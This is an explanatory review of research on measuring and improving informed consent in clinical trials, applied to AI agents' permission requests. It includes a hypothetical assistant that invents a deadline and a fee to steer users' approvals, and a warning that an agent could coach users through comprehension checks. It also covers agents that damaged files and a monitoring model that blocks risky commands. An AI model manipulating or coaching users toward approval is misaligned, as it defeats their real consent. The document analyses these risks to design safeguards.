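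*Digital Informed Consent/Assent in Clinical Trials Among Pregnant Women, Minors, and Adults* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 1,757 people in Spain, Romania and the United Kingdom who took an adapted QuIC. Depending on the group, average scores were 82 to 85 for tested understanding and 85 to 89 for perceived understanding, and about 97% of people were satisfied with the information. Of the 825 adults, 99 scored below 70% and only 21 of the 825 were dissatisfied, so at least 78 of the low scorers were satisfied. The trial was imaginary, and people could keep the materials open while they answered, which makes the test easier. People who had taken part in a trial before scored lower, though there were few of them. They may have skimmed what looked familiar, and an agent's regular users could easily do the same.

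Perceived understanding may depend on which choice a person made. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* (2025) compared prostate cancer patients who had joined a trial of surgery versus radiotherapy with patients who had declined. Those who declined rated their understanding lower on every item, although only four of the differences were statistically significant. People who feel less informed may be more likely to decline, or agreeing may make people feel that they must have understood. If the second explanation is even partly right, a survey sent to users who have just pressed "Approve" will overstate how well they understood the assistant's explanation.

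In the European study, people did badly on Part A statements that they had to reject or that contained a negative, and it is unclear whether the wording or the ideas confused them. The answer key is also open to dispute. The 2001 survey gave Part A to the clinicians who had obtained the patients' consent, and only 46% agreed that trials exist mainly to help future patients, compared with 75% of the patients. Either many clinicians share the misunderstanding found in some patients, or the official answer is less obvious than the scoring implies.

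The decisional conflict scale was the most common instrument in the reviews that Sprosen and colleagues examined. It has 16 statements about whether a person feels informed, clear about their values, supported, certain, and satisfied that they are deciding well, but it doesn't test knowledge. Strong agreement scores 0 and strong disagreement scores 4, and researchers rescale the total to run from 0 to 100. A result below 25 counts as low conflict and one above 37.5 as increased conflict. The scale is reliable, in that people who take it twice get similar scores. But a woman who is mistakenly certain that her 4% rate is fixed can agree with every statement and score 0. An assistant could improve her score by removing her doubts, including the ones she ought to have.

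### Asking people to explain

Multiple-choice tests have a different weakness, because the right answer is on the page. Applied Clinical Trials' *informed consent reading and understanding are not same* points out that they measure whether people can recognize an answer, not recall it. Random guessing gets 20% right on average with five options and 33% with three.

In the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR), a trained interviewer spends 15 to 20 minutes on 21 questions and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2. According to *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials* (Gillies, Duthie and colleagues, 2018), thirteen questions cover understanding, such as what the project is for. Three cover appreciation, or seeing that the facts apply to oneself. One of these asks whether the patient believes that researchers invited her mainly for her own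 benefit. Five cover reasoning, such as why she prefers one option to another. The interviewer also notes whether she can state a choice.

The MacCAT-CR has no passing score. *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* explains that assessors use the result as a guide to their own judgment. This is sensible, because the tool is meant to assess whether someone is competent to decide, and a competent person can still have misread the form. But relying on an assessor's judgment makes the tool hard to automate. The interview also takes 20 minutes, and few people would accept that before transferring $10,000.

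The University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) is a screening tool that takes about five minutes. It has ten questions, each worth up to 2 points, and researchers write model answers in advance. *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a trial protocol from Botswana, uses the usual cut-off of 14.5 out of 20. In testing, 89% of people who had capacity scored above that cut-off, and nobody who lacked capacity did. *SUCCEED Africa*, a project in four other African countries, uses an adapted version with a lower threshold of 12, and its researchers still apply their own judgment to people who score above it.

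A total score can also hide a serious mistake. One UBACC question is whether the study is primarily research or primarily treatment. A patient who gets it completely wrong and everything else right scores 18 and passes easily. For consent, requiring correct answers on a few essential points would be better than adding up ten scores. Those points would differ from case to case. In a South African genetics study, *Using iterative learning to improve understanding during the informed consent process*, researchers replaced the question about who pays for injuries with one about whether participants had to let the study store their cells.

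### Knowing a fact without applying it

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues gave the name "therapeutic misconception" to the mistake of taking research for individual treatment. They had interviewed psychiatric patients taking part in research and reported the results in 1982, according to *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007).

*Therapeutic Misconception* (Psychiatric News, 2021) describes one of Appelbaum's interviews, which shows why ordinary questions miss a patient's misunderstanding of how her own treatment will be chosen. A 25-year-old college-educated woman had joined a trial that compared two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. Without prompting, she described the three groups and mentioned that assignment was random. But when the interviewer asked how her own medication would be chosen, she had no idea. She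 hoped it wouldn't be by chance and thought each patient would probably get what she needed. Asked what "random" meant, she correctly defined it as a lottery, wondered aloud whether this study worked that way, and concluded that it did not.

She knew what the form said and what the words meant, so she would have gotten full marks on a recall test. But she still believed that someone would choose a drug to suit her.

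In 1987 Appelbaum and colleagues reported on 88 participants in psychiatric research, of whom 60% did not know that assignment was random and 44% did not realize that they might get a placebo. Half expected doctors to adjust the dose to their needs. Later studies found the same therapeutic misconception among patients with many kinds of conditions, contrary to some researchers' objection that psychiatric patients were a special case. In 2012 the group published a ten-item scale that covers three mistaken beliefs. Of the trial participants they tested, 35% showed signs of misunderstanding the benefits, 24.5% thought the study would tailor treatment to them, and 15% misunderstood its purpose. About half had at least one of these beliefs. Henderson and colleagues found no consistent definition of the misconception in the literature, so prevalence figures from different studies may not be comparable.

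A recent trial suggests that people can also understand facts without being able to apply them when the decision isn't about treatment. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025), Chan, Silberman and colleagues gave 175 patients and caregivers in Toronto information about a research registry, by video or on paper. Both groups got about 90% of the eleven factual questions right. A twelfth question, the only one that required them to apply the facts to themselves, asked whether they were eligible to join. Only 35% answered correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing on a true-or-false question. A single question is weak evidence, and some participants may have found it odd to be asked about joining a registry that was only an example.

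Some patients apply the facts but get the odds wrong. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023) discusses this as "therapeutic misestimation", in which people greatly overestimate a trial's benefits or underestimate its risks. How much the error matters depends on the person. A small chance of nerve damage in the fingertips might not trouble most patients, but a professional violinist who underestimates it has made a serious mistake.

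For the savings account, "Can the bank change the rate?" tests recall. "If the bank cuts the rate to 1% in March, what happens to your money?" tests whether the woman understands that the fact applies to her. Asking how likely she thinks a cut is would show whether she misjudges the chance. Teach-back, in which people explain the information in their own words and someone corrects them, can include these questions.

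### Marteau's measure of informed choice

All these tools measure what people know or feel, but not whether their decision fits what they want. In 2001, Theresa Marteau and colleagues tried to add that check with the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, developed for medical screening. It combines an eight-question knowledge test, a four-item scale of attitudes toward the screening test, and a record of whether the person took the screening test. Researchers split the knowledge and attitude scores into high and low, and classify each choice as follows:

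| Knowledge and attitude | Accepts | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| Good knowledge, positive attitude | Informed | Uninformed |
| Good knowledge, negative attitude | Uninformed | Informed |
| Poor knowledge, either attitude | Uninformed | Uninformed |

A woman might accept a mammogram because she believes, among other mistakes, that a positive result always means cancer. If her knowledge score is low, her choice is uninformed, however keen she is to be screened. Another woman might know that screening finds some cancers early but also leads to some unnecessary treatment. If she declines because she dislikes that trade-off, her choice is informed. A clinic that measured success by attendance would count only the first woman's choice as a success.

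The measure's weak point is how it splits scores into categories. A Dutch study of pregnancy scans, *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan* (2023), counts four correct answers out of six as good knowledge, while *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening* requires eight out of thirteen. In *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, a trial for people with multiple sclerosis, the cut-off is the score that the top 30% of patients reach at baseline, so most patients count as uninformed at the start no matter how much they know. *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation* (Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues, 2016) criticizes these thresholds and the practice of reducing informed choice to a yes or no. Some researchers now avoid the problem. *Effectiveness of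 a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, for example, reports knowledge and attitudes as continuous scores without combining them.

A persuasive adviser creates a more serious problem for the attitude scale. If an assistant makes the woman enthusiastic about the new account and she then approves the transfer, her attitude matches her choice, and she passes as long as she knows enough facts. To detect this influence, researchers need to record what people want before the assistant starts talking. Experiments on AI persuasion often measure how much a person's beliefs change, but that doesn't show whether the change suits the person.

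### An invented example with two assistants

In an invented example, two assistants each ask 100 users to approve a change to their accounts. Every user stated their aims before the conversation, and the change suits the aims of 50 users in each group. Assistant A gets approval from 47 of the 50 users whose aims the change suits and 46 of the 50 whose aims it doesn't. Assistant B gets approval from 46 and 14, respectively.

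| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited users who approve | 47 of 50 (0.94) | 46 of 50 (0.92) |
| Unsuited users who approve | 46 of 50 (0.92) | 14 of 50 (0.28) |
| Overall approval rate | 93% | 60% |
| Difference between groups | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| d′ | about 0.15 | about 2.0 |

Assistant B got one fewer approval than assistant A from users whom the change suited, and 32 fewer from users whom it didn't. A's users approved almost regardless of whether the change suited their aims, but a developer who tracked approvals would still keep A because it got more of them.

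The last row comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. A yes from a suited user is a hit, and a yes from an unsuited user is a false alarm. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 0.5 gives 0, and 0.92 gives about 1.41. For A, the result is 1.55 − 1.41, or about 0.15. For B, it is 1.41 − (−0.58), or about 2.0. A score of 0 means that approvals are unrelated to users' aims.

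The simple difference is easier to explain, but d′ is more informative when nearly everyone says yes. Rates of 99% and 90% differ by 0.09, as do rates of 55% and 46%, but d′ is about 1.0 for the first pair and only about 0.2 for the second. This is because refusals are ten times as common among unsuited users in the first pair and only slightly more common in the second. The formula assumes bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, and d′ can't be computed if everyone in a group gives the same answer. It is also imprecise with 50 users per group. A's 0.15 has a standard error of roughly 0.4, so it is indistinguishable from 0, whereas B is clearly better than chance.

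### Why cheaper measures won't do

Approval rates are a poor substitute for the comparison above, although companies already log them, along with satisfaction ratings and time on screen. In the invented example, the approval rate ranks the assistants in the wrong order, and real studies also find that agreement is a poor sign of understanding. Tănase and colleagues found no significant difference in test scores among people who would sign, people who would not, and people who said it depended. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, a 2017 trial by Appelbaum and colleagues, 154 people considered joining hypothetical studies. Those who first watched a video about how trials differ from treatment scored 24.9 on the misconception scale, which runs from 10 to 50, against 30.9 for the others. About 52% of them were willing to join, compared with 56% of the others. That difference is small enough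 to be chance, so counting approvals would not have revealed the noticeable improvement in their understanding.

Satisfaction fails as a measure of understanding because people who have misunderstood, like the cancer patients and the European adults, don't know it and so have nothing to complain about. Time on screen is slightly more useful, since nobody can understand a page that she closed after one second. But someone who stays longer may be reading carefully, confused or on the phone. In the Toronto trial, the video took 48 seconds longer than the written form, with no clear gain in comprehension. In the 2001 cancer survey, the length of the consent discussion did not predict scores. Patients who waited until after the first discussion to sign scored about 3 points higher, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

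### What a good score leaves open

Assistant B's d′ of 2.0 doesn't show that its users understood anything. Suppose B knew everyone's aims, invented a deadline to rush the users whose aims the option suited, and invented a fee to scare off most of the others. Approvals would match aims well, even though B had manipulated nearly everybody. A high d′ should therefore be paired with a comprehension test, but even the two together don't show that approval was voluntary, since a person can know all the facts and still give in because the agent asked her five times. A low d′ isn't conclusive either, because some users will learn something during the conversation and sensibly change their aims.

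Researchers have done little to measure voluntariness directly. Gillies and colleagues counted 179 questions in 14 consent instruments, and 87% of them tested understanding or knowledge. Only nine, all from the Decision Making Control Instrument, dealt with people's sense of control over the decision. People using this instrument agree or disagree with statements such as "I was powerless in the face of this decision." In *Using technology to increase reach and optimize consent experience* (2025), which compared consent processes for a genetic research program, people strongly disagreed with that statement whichever process they went through. Their answers may well be accurate, since the DNA study was voluntary. But the instrument can detect only pressure that people notice, and on the hidden-influence account of manipulation, people don't notice successful manipulation.

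Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, raise this problem for chatbots that seek consent to medical research. They argue that enrollment rates can't reveal coercion, because rates also depend on things like staffing and how easily people can get the information, and that participants may not realize the chatbot influenced them. They suggest that such a chatbot should be no more or less persuasive than a human researcher. Nobody has a good measure of how persuasive human researchers are, but a chatbot at least leaves a transcript. Reviewers could read assistant B's transcript and find the invented deadline, which no questionnaire given to its users would have revealed.

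## Trials that tried to raise understanding in medical and research consent

People who join medical research often do not understand basic facts about it. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of studies from 1961 to 2006 in which only 54% of participants adequately understood the aim of the research and 44% understood that they could withdraw. Researchers have tried to improve understanding since at least 1969, when Epstein and Lasagna tested a shorter consent form on hospital employees. Readers of the short form scored 67% on average, compared with 45% for readers of the ordinary one, a gain that few later trials have matched.

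### Four reviews of the trials

*Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (Flory and Emanuel, 2004) is an early systematic review, a search for every trial that meets criteria set in advance. Flory and Emanuel found 42 trials and thought longer one-to-one conversations were the most promising approach. Every trial that quizzed people and corrected their mistakes had raised scores, but they worried that participants might only have memorized the answers.

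In *Interventions to improve patient comprehension in informed consent* (2011), Schenker and colleagues reviewed 44 trials on consent to ordinary medical procedures rather than research. All the trials involved actual patients who needed a procedure. The interventions generally improved comprehension, and no kind was clearly better than the others. But only 6 of the 44 trials tested patients on all four main topics: the procedure, its risks, its benefits and the alternatives.

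Nishimura and colleagues reviewed 54 interventions to raise understanding in research consent, all from randomized trials. They pooled 22 of the results using the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. An effect of 0.5 means that the average person in the intervention group outscored about 69% of the comparison group. Videos and other multimedia had an effect of 0.30, but the confidence interval ran from −0.23 to 0.84, so they may have had no effect. Longer discussions had an effect of 0.53 according to the paper's abstract but 1.03 according to its main text. Improved forms had the largest effect, at 1.73.

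That last figure is hard to believe. It would place the average reader of an improved form above about 96% of the people who read the ordinary one, which doesn't match the raw scores. Seven of the improved forms were for real studies, and their median gain was two percentage points. The pooled effect was much larger in simulations, where people only imagined joining a study (2.23), than in real studies (0.57, with a confidence interval that included zero).

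*Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser, Nouri and colleagues, 2020) updated the review of medical procedures with 52 newer trials of 60 interventions. The trials differed too much to pool, so Glaser and colleagues counted how many interventions produced a statistically significant improvement in comprehension. The table shows their counts beside the equivalent counts for research consent from Nishimura's review.

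| Kind of intervention | Research consent, trials up to 2010 | Medical procedures, trials from 2008 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Written material | 9 of 22 | 6 of 14 |
| Video and other multimedia | 5 of 16 | 15 of 27 |
| Interactive computer programs | no separate count | 11 of 13 |
| Longer discussion | 3 of 6 | no separate count |
| Quiz with feedback, or teach-back | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Interactive methods do best in the right-hand column, but these counts are crude, because a small trial can miss a real effect and a large one can count as a success even if its effect is trivial. Glaser and colleagues judged 44% of the trials they reviewed to be at high risk of bias. Those trials don't explain the lead of interactive methods, though, which succeeded in 5 of 6 high-risk trials and 6 of 7 others.

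### Shorter and clearer forms

The largest test of a shorter form took place inside START, a trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, randomly assigned 154 research sites to use either the standard form, of about 5,900 words, or a concise one of about 1,800. More than 4,200 participants answered a survey, and the median comprehension score was 13 out of 16 in both groups. Of those who had the standard form, 82% knew that chance decided who started treatment early, compared with 80% of those who had the concise one. Fewer participants complained about length when they had the concise form.

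Lord, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Parental Comprehension of Standard and Simplified Information Consent Forms*, found a similar result among 150 parents at a Montreal children's hospital who read about a fictional diabetes drug. The average score was 17.8 out of 25 with the standard form and 17.9 with a form cut by nearly half.

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (March 2026) was more encouraging. In it, 334 US adults imagined that they were patients considering a stroke-prevention study. Each read one of three forms and then answered 28 questions without looking back at it.

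| Form | Reading level | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 21 pages, from a real study | just below 11th grade | 65.7% |
| 14 pages | below 6th grade | 79.3% |
| 3 pages | below 6th grade | 69.3% |

The 14-page form probably succeeded because its writers made the text much easier, with shorter sentences, common words and tables. The concise START form was only about one school grade easier than the standard one. Readers needed 11 or 12 years of schooling for both Montreal forms, partly because Quebec requires about 1,400 words of legal clauses that the researchers could not change. *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, by Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues, also found a benefit from plain language among 192 adults tested online. Both successes came from online surveys, however, and Nishimura's review gives reason to expect the same forms to help less in a real clinic.

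Length by itself seems to matter less. The three-page form was as easy to read as the 14-page one, but its readers did no better on the 28 questions than those who got the 21-page form, and more of them wanted further detail about the study's procedures. Some of the questions may have concerned details that three pages had no room for. A very short form can work if people help decide what it keeps. Krishnamurti and Argo asked potential trial participants which information mattered most and built a form around their answers. It was 86% shorter than the original and people understood it equally well, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Krishnamurti worked.

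BlackDoctor's *Shorter Clinical Trial Consent Forms Improve Participant Comprehension* reports that 93% to 96% of readers in each group of the March 2026 trial felt well informed or very well informed, although the groups' average comprehension scores differed by up to 14 points. Readers' sense of being informed therefore did not show which form worked best.

### Videos and pictures

The evidence that video improves understanding is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Gouda, Glover and colleagues' *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026), 1,535 people considered joining a real study of heart health. Some read only text, and the others also got a video featuring a physician, a patient or an animation. Between 84% and 87% of each group passed a short comprehension test, with no significant differences. Only people who had agreed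 to join took the test, so the trial didn't measure whether video improved understanding among those who declined.

"Multimedia" also covers very different formats. One trial in Nishimura's review only moved the ordinary form to a computer screen, and its readers scored 79%, while those who read it on paper scored 81%. In another, Tait and colleagues (2010) showed parents online information about risks and benefits. Parents who saw pictographs, small pictures that represent numbers of people, scored 67%, compared with 49% for those who read the same information as text. Tables did no better than text. The pictographs made the numbers easier to understand, which a video of a physician reading out a form does not do.

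### Conversation, quizzes and teach-back

Talking to people produced some of the clearest gains in real studies. In Aaronson and colleagues (1996), an oncology nurse telephoned cancer patients who were considering a clinical trial, in addition to the usual consent discussion. Those patients scored 83%, compared with 66% for patients who got no call. In a study in Vellore, India, however, parents who discussed the research in a group with a nurse scored no higher than parents who had individual counseling; both scored 73%.

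Suppose a surgeon using teach-back is going to remove a man's gallbladder through small cuts. She tells him that she may have to switch to a larger cut during the operation. Then she says she wants to make sure she explained that properly, and asks him what might change during the operation. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) calls her remark about checking her explanation a framing statement. It presents the question as a test of her explanation rather than his intelligence, so he has less reason to pretend he understands.

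The man answers that if the small cuts don't work, the surgeon will stop and they will talk about it another day. He heard everything she said but misunderstood it. She explains that he will be asleep, so she will go straight on to the larger cut and needs his permission now. He nods, but she doesn't take that as an answer and asks what he would think had happened if he woke up with a long scar. He replies that she must have had to switch, and that he had agreed to it beforehand. She waits for this answer before asking whether he wants the operation.

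A form could have prevented this mistake only if its writer had foreseen it. The main advantage of teach-back over passive disclosure is probably that the patient's own account shows the clinician what to correct. Teach-back may also work because people pay more attention when they expect questions, and because recalling a fact strengthens memory for it more than rereading it does. Interactive methods also tend to give people extra time and information, and the trials rarely separate this from the interaction itself. But two interactive programs in Glaser's review raised comprehension even though they replaced the usual consent process instead of adding to it, so extra material is probably not the whole explanation.

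Interactive features may have to be compulsory to improve understanding. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, a review of electronic consent, describes a study in which people understood a highly interactive version better than less interactive ones. In two other studies, linking key terms to further information made no significant difference to understanding. Curious readers can follow a link, but someone who wrongly believes she has already understood has little reason to.

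Teach-back and feedback improved understanding in every trial Glaser counted, but there were only three, and at least one of the gains was small. Fink and colleagues (2010) had clinicians ask patients to repeat key facts before signing consent for one of four operations. Those patients scored 71.4% on average, compared with 68.2% for patients who had the same computer-based explanation without repeating anything. Kesänen and colleagues gave patients awaiting spinal surgery a 27-item true-or-false test, returned it with corrections, and had a nurse go over it with them by telephone. These patients knew more than the comparison group when they entered hospital, and still did six months after the operation.

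### Decision aids

Most of these interventions explain one proposal that a doctor or researcher has already made. A decision aid instead sets out the options, with evidence about the benefits and harms of each, and helps people work out what matters to them. A decision aid about joint replacement might help a patient weigh months of recovery against years of less pain.

There is much more evidence for decision aids than for teach-back. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), Cochrane's latest review on the subject, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. Decision aids raised knowledge by about 12 points out of 100, which the reviewers rated as high-certainty evidence. People who used them were also nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician.

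More importantly for consent, people who used a decision aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values. This result came from 21 trials, and the reviewers had only moderate certainty in it. It is still the best evidence in this literature that better information changes who consents, and that it brings more people's decisions in line with their values.

In Cochrane's *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*, "usual care" could mean general information or nothing at all, so some of the 12 points may come from giving people any decent information. The aids added only about a minute and a half to consultations when clinicians used them during the visit, and no time when patients used them beforehand.

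### Do better-informed people agree less?

Hospitals that want volunteers have fairly little reason to fear that explaining a study properly will drive them away. Wherever Nishimura and colleagues could compare enrollment in real studies, it stayed the same or rose, except in one trial, where it fell. In that trial, Simes and colleagues (1986) had physicians follow a uniform procedure and tell cancer patients everything about the proposed treatment. These patients scored 74% on understanding, compared with 62% without the procedure. Perhaps some of them learned something that gave them a good reason to refuse.

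Other evidence also suggests that full information sometimes reduces agreement. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarizes a 1998 review of 14 studies, in which consent rates tended to be lower when people had more information and more time to reflect. An ethical requester has to accept this. If some people are agreeing because they have misunderstood, a better explanation should lead some of them to decline.

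Agreement can also rise without any evidence of better understanding. ILCN, a lung cancer news site, describes a trial in which 240 volunteers with cancer read a consent form of either 2,000 or 6,000 words and gave their opinions. Of those who read the short form, 84% were willing to join the study, compared with 73% of those who read the long one.

An unchanged enrollment rate is ambiguous too. It could mean that nobody's decision changed or, for example, that ten people who would have regretted joining declined and ten who had been needlessly afraid joined. Researchers could distinguish these cases only if they had recorded people's aims beforehand.

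Better explanations don't seem to make patients more anxious. *Interventions to promote informed consent* (2013), a Cochrane review of 65 randomized trials with about 9,000 patients, found that interventions raised knowledge without significantly changing anxiety or satisfaction with the consent process. In a more recent trial, *Impact of the clinical role of interventional radiologists*, patients whose radiologists took on a clinical role scored twice as high on understanding as the comparison group by the day of the procedure. They were also more satisfied and slightly less anxious.

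### How far to trust the scores

Many of the gains depend on unvalidated tests. In Glaser's review, 81% of trials used a comprehension measure that was neither validated nor adapted from a validated one. A team that writes both the explanation and the test can easily end up asking about whatever its explanation emphasizes.

Many of the trials also left out important questions. Of those in Glaser's review, 85% tested whether patients understood the risks, but only 35% asked about benefits and 31% about alternatives. Glaser and colleagues suggest that the same emphasis in earlier trials reflected more concern with avoiding malpractice claims than with patients' autonomy. A patient could do very well on a test of the risks without knowing that she had another option. Similarly, the woman with $10,000 in her checking account could know everything that might go wrong with the transfer without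 knowing that her own bank would pay her nearly as much.

Flory and Emanuel's worry about memorized answers applies most obviously to quizzes. In a 1983 trial, elderly volunteers who got any question wrong took the same quiz again, up to three times. They averaged 89%, compared with 69% for volunteers who took it once. Some of them surely learned something about the study, but anyone who tries the same questions three times will also learn the answers. The surgeon's last question to the gallbladder patient was harder to answer from memory because it described a situation she had not mentioned before.

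Simulations are a harder problem because it is unclear which way they bias the results. Lord and colleagues had to print "Fake Study" across their forms, and they acknowledge that the parents in their study may have been less emotionally involved than parents facing a real decision. Someone with a sick child might read much more carefully, or be too frightened to take anything in. In Nishimura's review, improved forms looked better in simulations than in real studies, while longer discussions did best in the only real study in the pooled result.

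Short follow-up is only a modest weakness of these trials. In Glaser's review, 22 trials tested people within an hour of the consent discussion, and 23 tested them more than a day later. The 2013 Cochrane review found clear benefits at 15 days or more. A person needs to understand the information when she makes the decision. Remembering it matters when her permission continues, since a participant who has forgotten that she can withdraw is unlikely to do so.

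The trials provide little evidence about people with low health literacy, who most need help. Only 4 of the 52 trials in Glaser's review examined whether effects differed with health literacy, and another 4 explicitly excluded people with low literacy. In START, 93% of participants with postgraduate education understood randomization, compared with 73% of those who had not finished high school. An intervention could raise average understanding without narrowing this gap.

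People who understand a study better may still feel that they had no choice about joining. When Grady and colleagues asked the START participants whether they could have refused to join, 86% said yes. About one in seven did not, although they had signed a form meant to record a voluntary decision.

### What an AI intermediary can rely on

The best-supported finding is that people learn more when someone sets out the options and the evidence for each, as decision aids do. An AI intermediary that presents a savings transfer should therefore show the alternatives, including leaving the money where it is, and ask what the user needs the money for, rather than just reword the approval message. Plain language is still worthwhile, and a shorter message saves the user time, but the trials don't justify assuming that someone who received a short, clear message has understood it.

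Teach-back has less evidence to support it, and the size of its benefit is uncertain. It is still sensible when a mistake would be serious, because it detects misunderstandings as well as preventing them. Even if it raised average scores by only three points, it would let the intermediary stop before acting on a permission that the user had plainly misunderstood. Inviting the user to "ask me anything" is not a substitute, because it works like the links that made no difference in the electronic consent studies.

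Software might use teach-back more consistently than doctors do. Seely and colleagues cite a study in which medical residents believed they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. A program can use it every time, but when an errand has dozens of steps, an agent would have to save teach-back for the few permissions that matter most.

In the teach-back trials, nurses and physicians questioned patients and decided whether their answers were good enough. An AI agent that needs the user's consent to finish its task would be grading the answers that determine whether it can get that consent. It could accept a vague reply or coach the user until she repeated the right phrase. Someone other than the requester should set the standard for a passing answer and check a sample of the transcripts.

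## What people do with consent screens and AI agents' permission requests

Researchers were studying how people respond to license terms, app permissions and cookie banners long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two early findings. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found in a field experiment, *Trained to accept?* (2010), that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few Android users paid attention to the permissions on an app's installation screen or understood them.

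Cookie banners, which ask visitors to let a website store small files that can track them, have done no better. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) found that only 11.8% of the consent pop-ups it examined met minimum requirements drawn from European law. In its field experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Moving a button presumably doesn't change what people think of tracking, so many of the extra acceptances were mere compliance. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a manual check of 300 consent notices on news sites, which found that 297 used dark patterns, meaning designs that trick or mislead people into agreeing.

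People agree without reading partly because of bad design and partly because of habituation, the gradual weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Someone who has clicked "OK" on fifty harmless dialogs has learned that reading them is a waste of time, and may click "OK" on the next before taking in what it says. Böhme and Köpsell's result suggests that the habit carries over to new dialogs that look like the old ones. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when software asks for permission too often, includes habituation as well as tiredness and impatience.

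People don't ignore every warning, however. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the vast majority of users heeded their browser's warnings about insecure or malicious websites. Those warnings fill the whole page, and most people seldom see one.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Most AI agents ask for permission much as older software does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve individual actions, 16 let users confine the agent to certain folders or services, and 14 let them write rules for it. Wang and colleagues think that approving individual actions protects users well but demands a great deal of attention. It gives no protection if the user approves every request.

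In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and warns that so much clicking leads to approval fatigue. By August 2026 the acceptance rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were inattentive. A good agent mostly asks to do things its user wants done, so its approval rate should be high. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 70 of which its user should refuse. A careful user refuses exactly those 70, while a careless user refuses 7% at random, turning down about 65 harmless requests and only 5 of the bad ones. Both approve 93%, so telling them apart requires working out which requests deserved approval.

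The 93% figure also leaves out everyone who has stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The figure may therefore miss the people least inclined to read prompts.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual requests. The contrast is suggestive because it shows users are willing to say no. But people often reject a plan because they want it done slightly differently, and there is rarely a better version of a single command to ask for.

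Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands.

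Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no files of their own to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. These testers may have learned to click through prompts in other software, assumed that nothing in a test could do harm, or failed to understand the command. If they didn't understand it, asking them less often would not have helped.

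### Prompts that tell the user too little

Findings by Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggest that lack of understanding is part of the problem. They analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked users' files or had flaws that might let them do so. How users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the action would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

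These numbers show that reading a permission prompt is sometimes useless. A command can look routine and still run a script whose contents never appear on the screen, so even an expert who reads every word approves it based on a description that leaves out the important part. The harm can also be permanent. Users could not recover what they had lost in 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew whether recovery was possible. The numbers don't measure how often agents cause damage, because people rarely post about an agent that worked. They also don't establish that automatic approval is more dangerous than a bad prompt, since nobody knows how many users relied on each.

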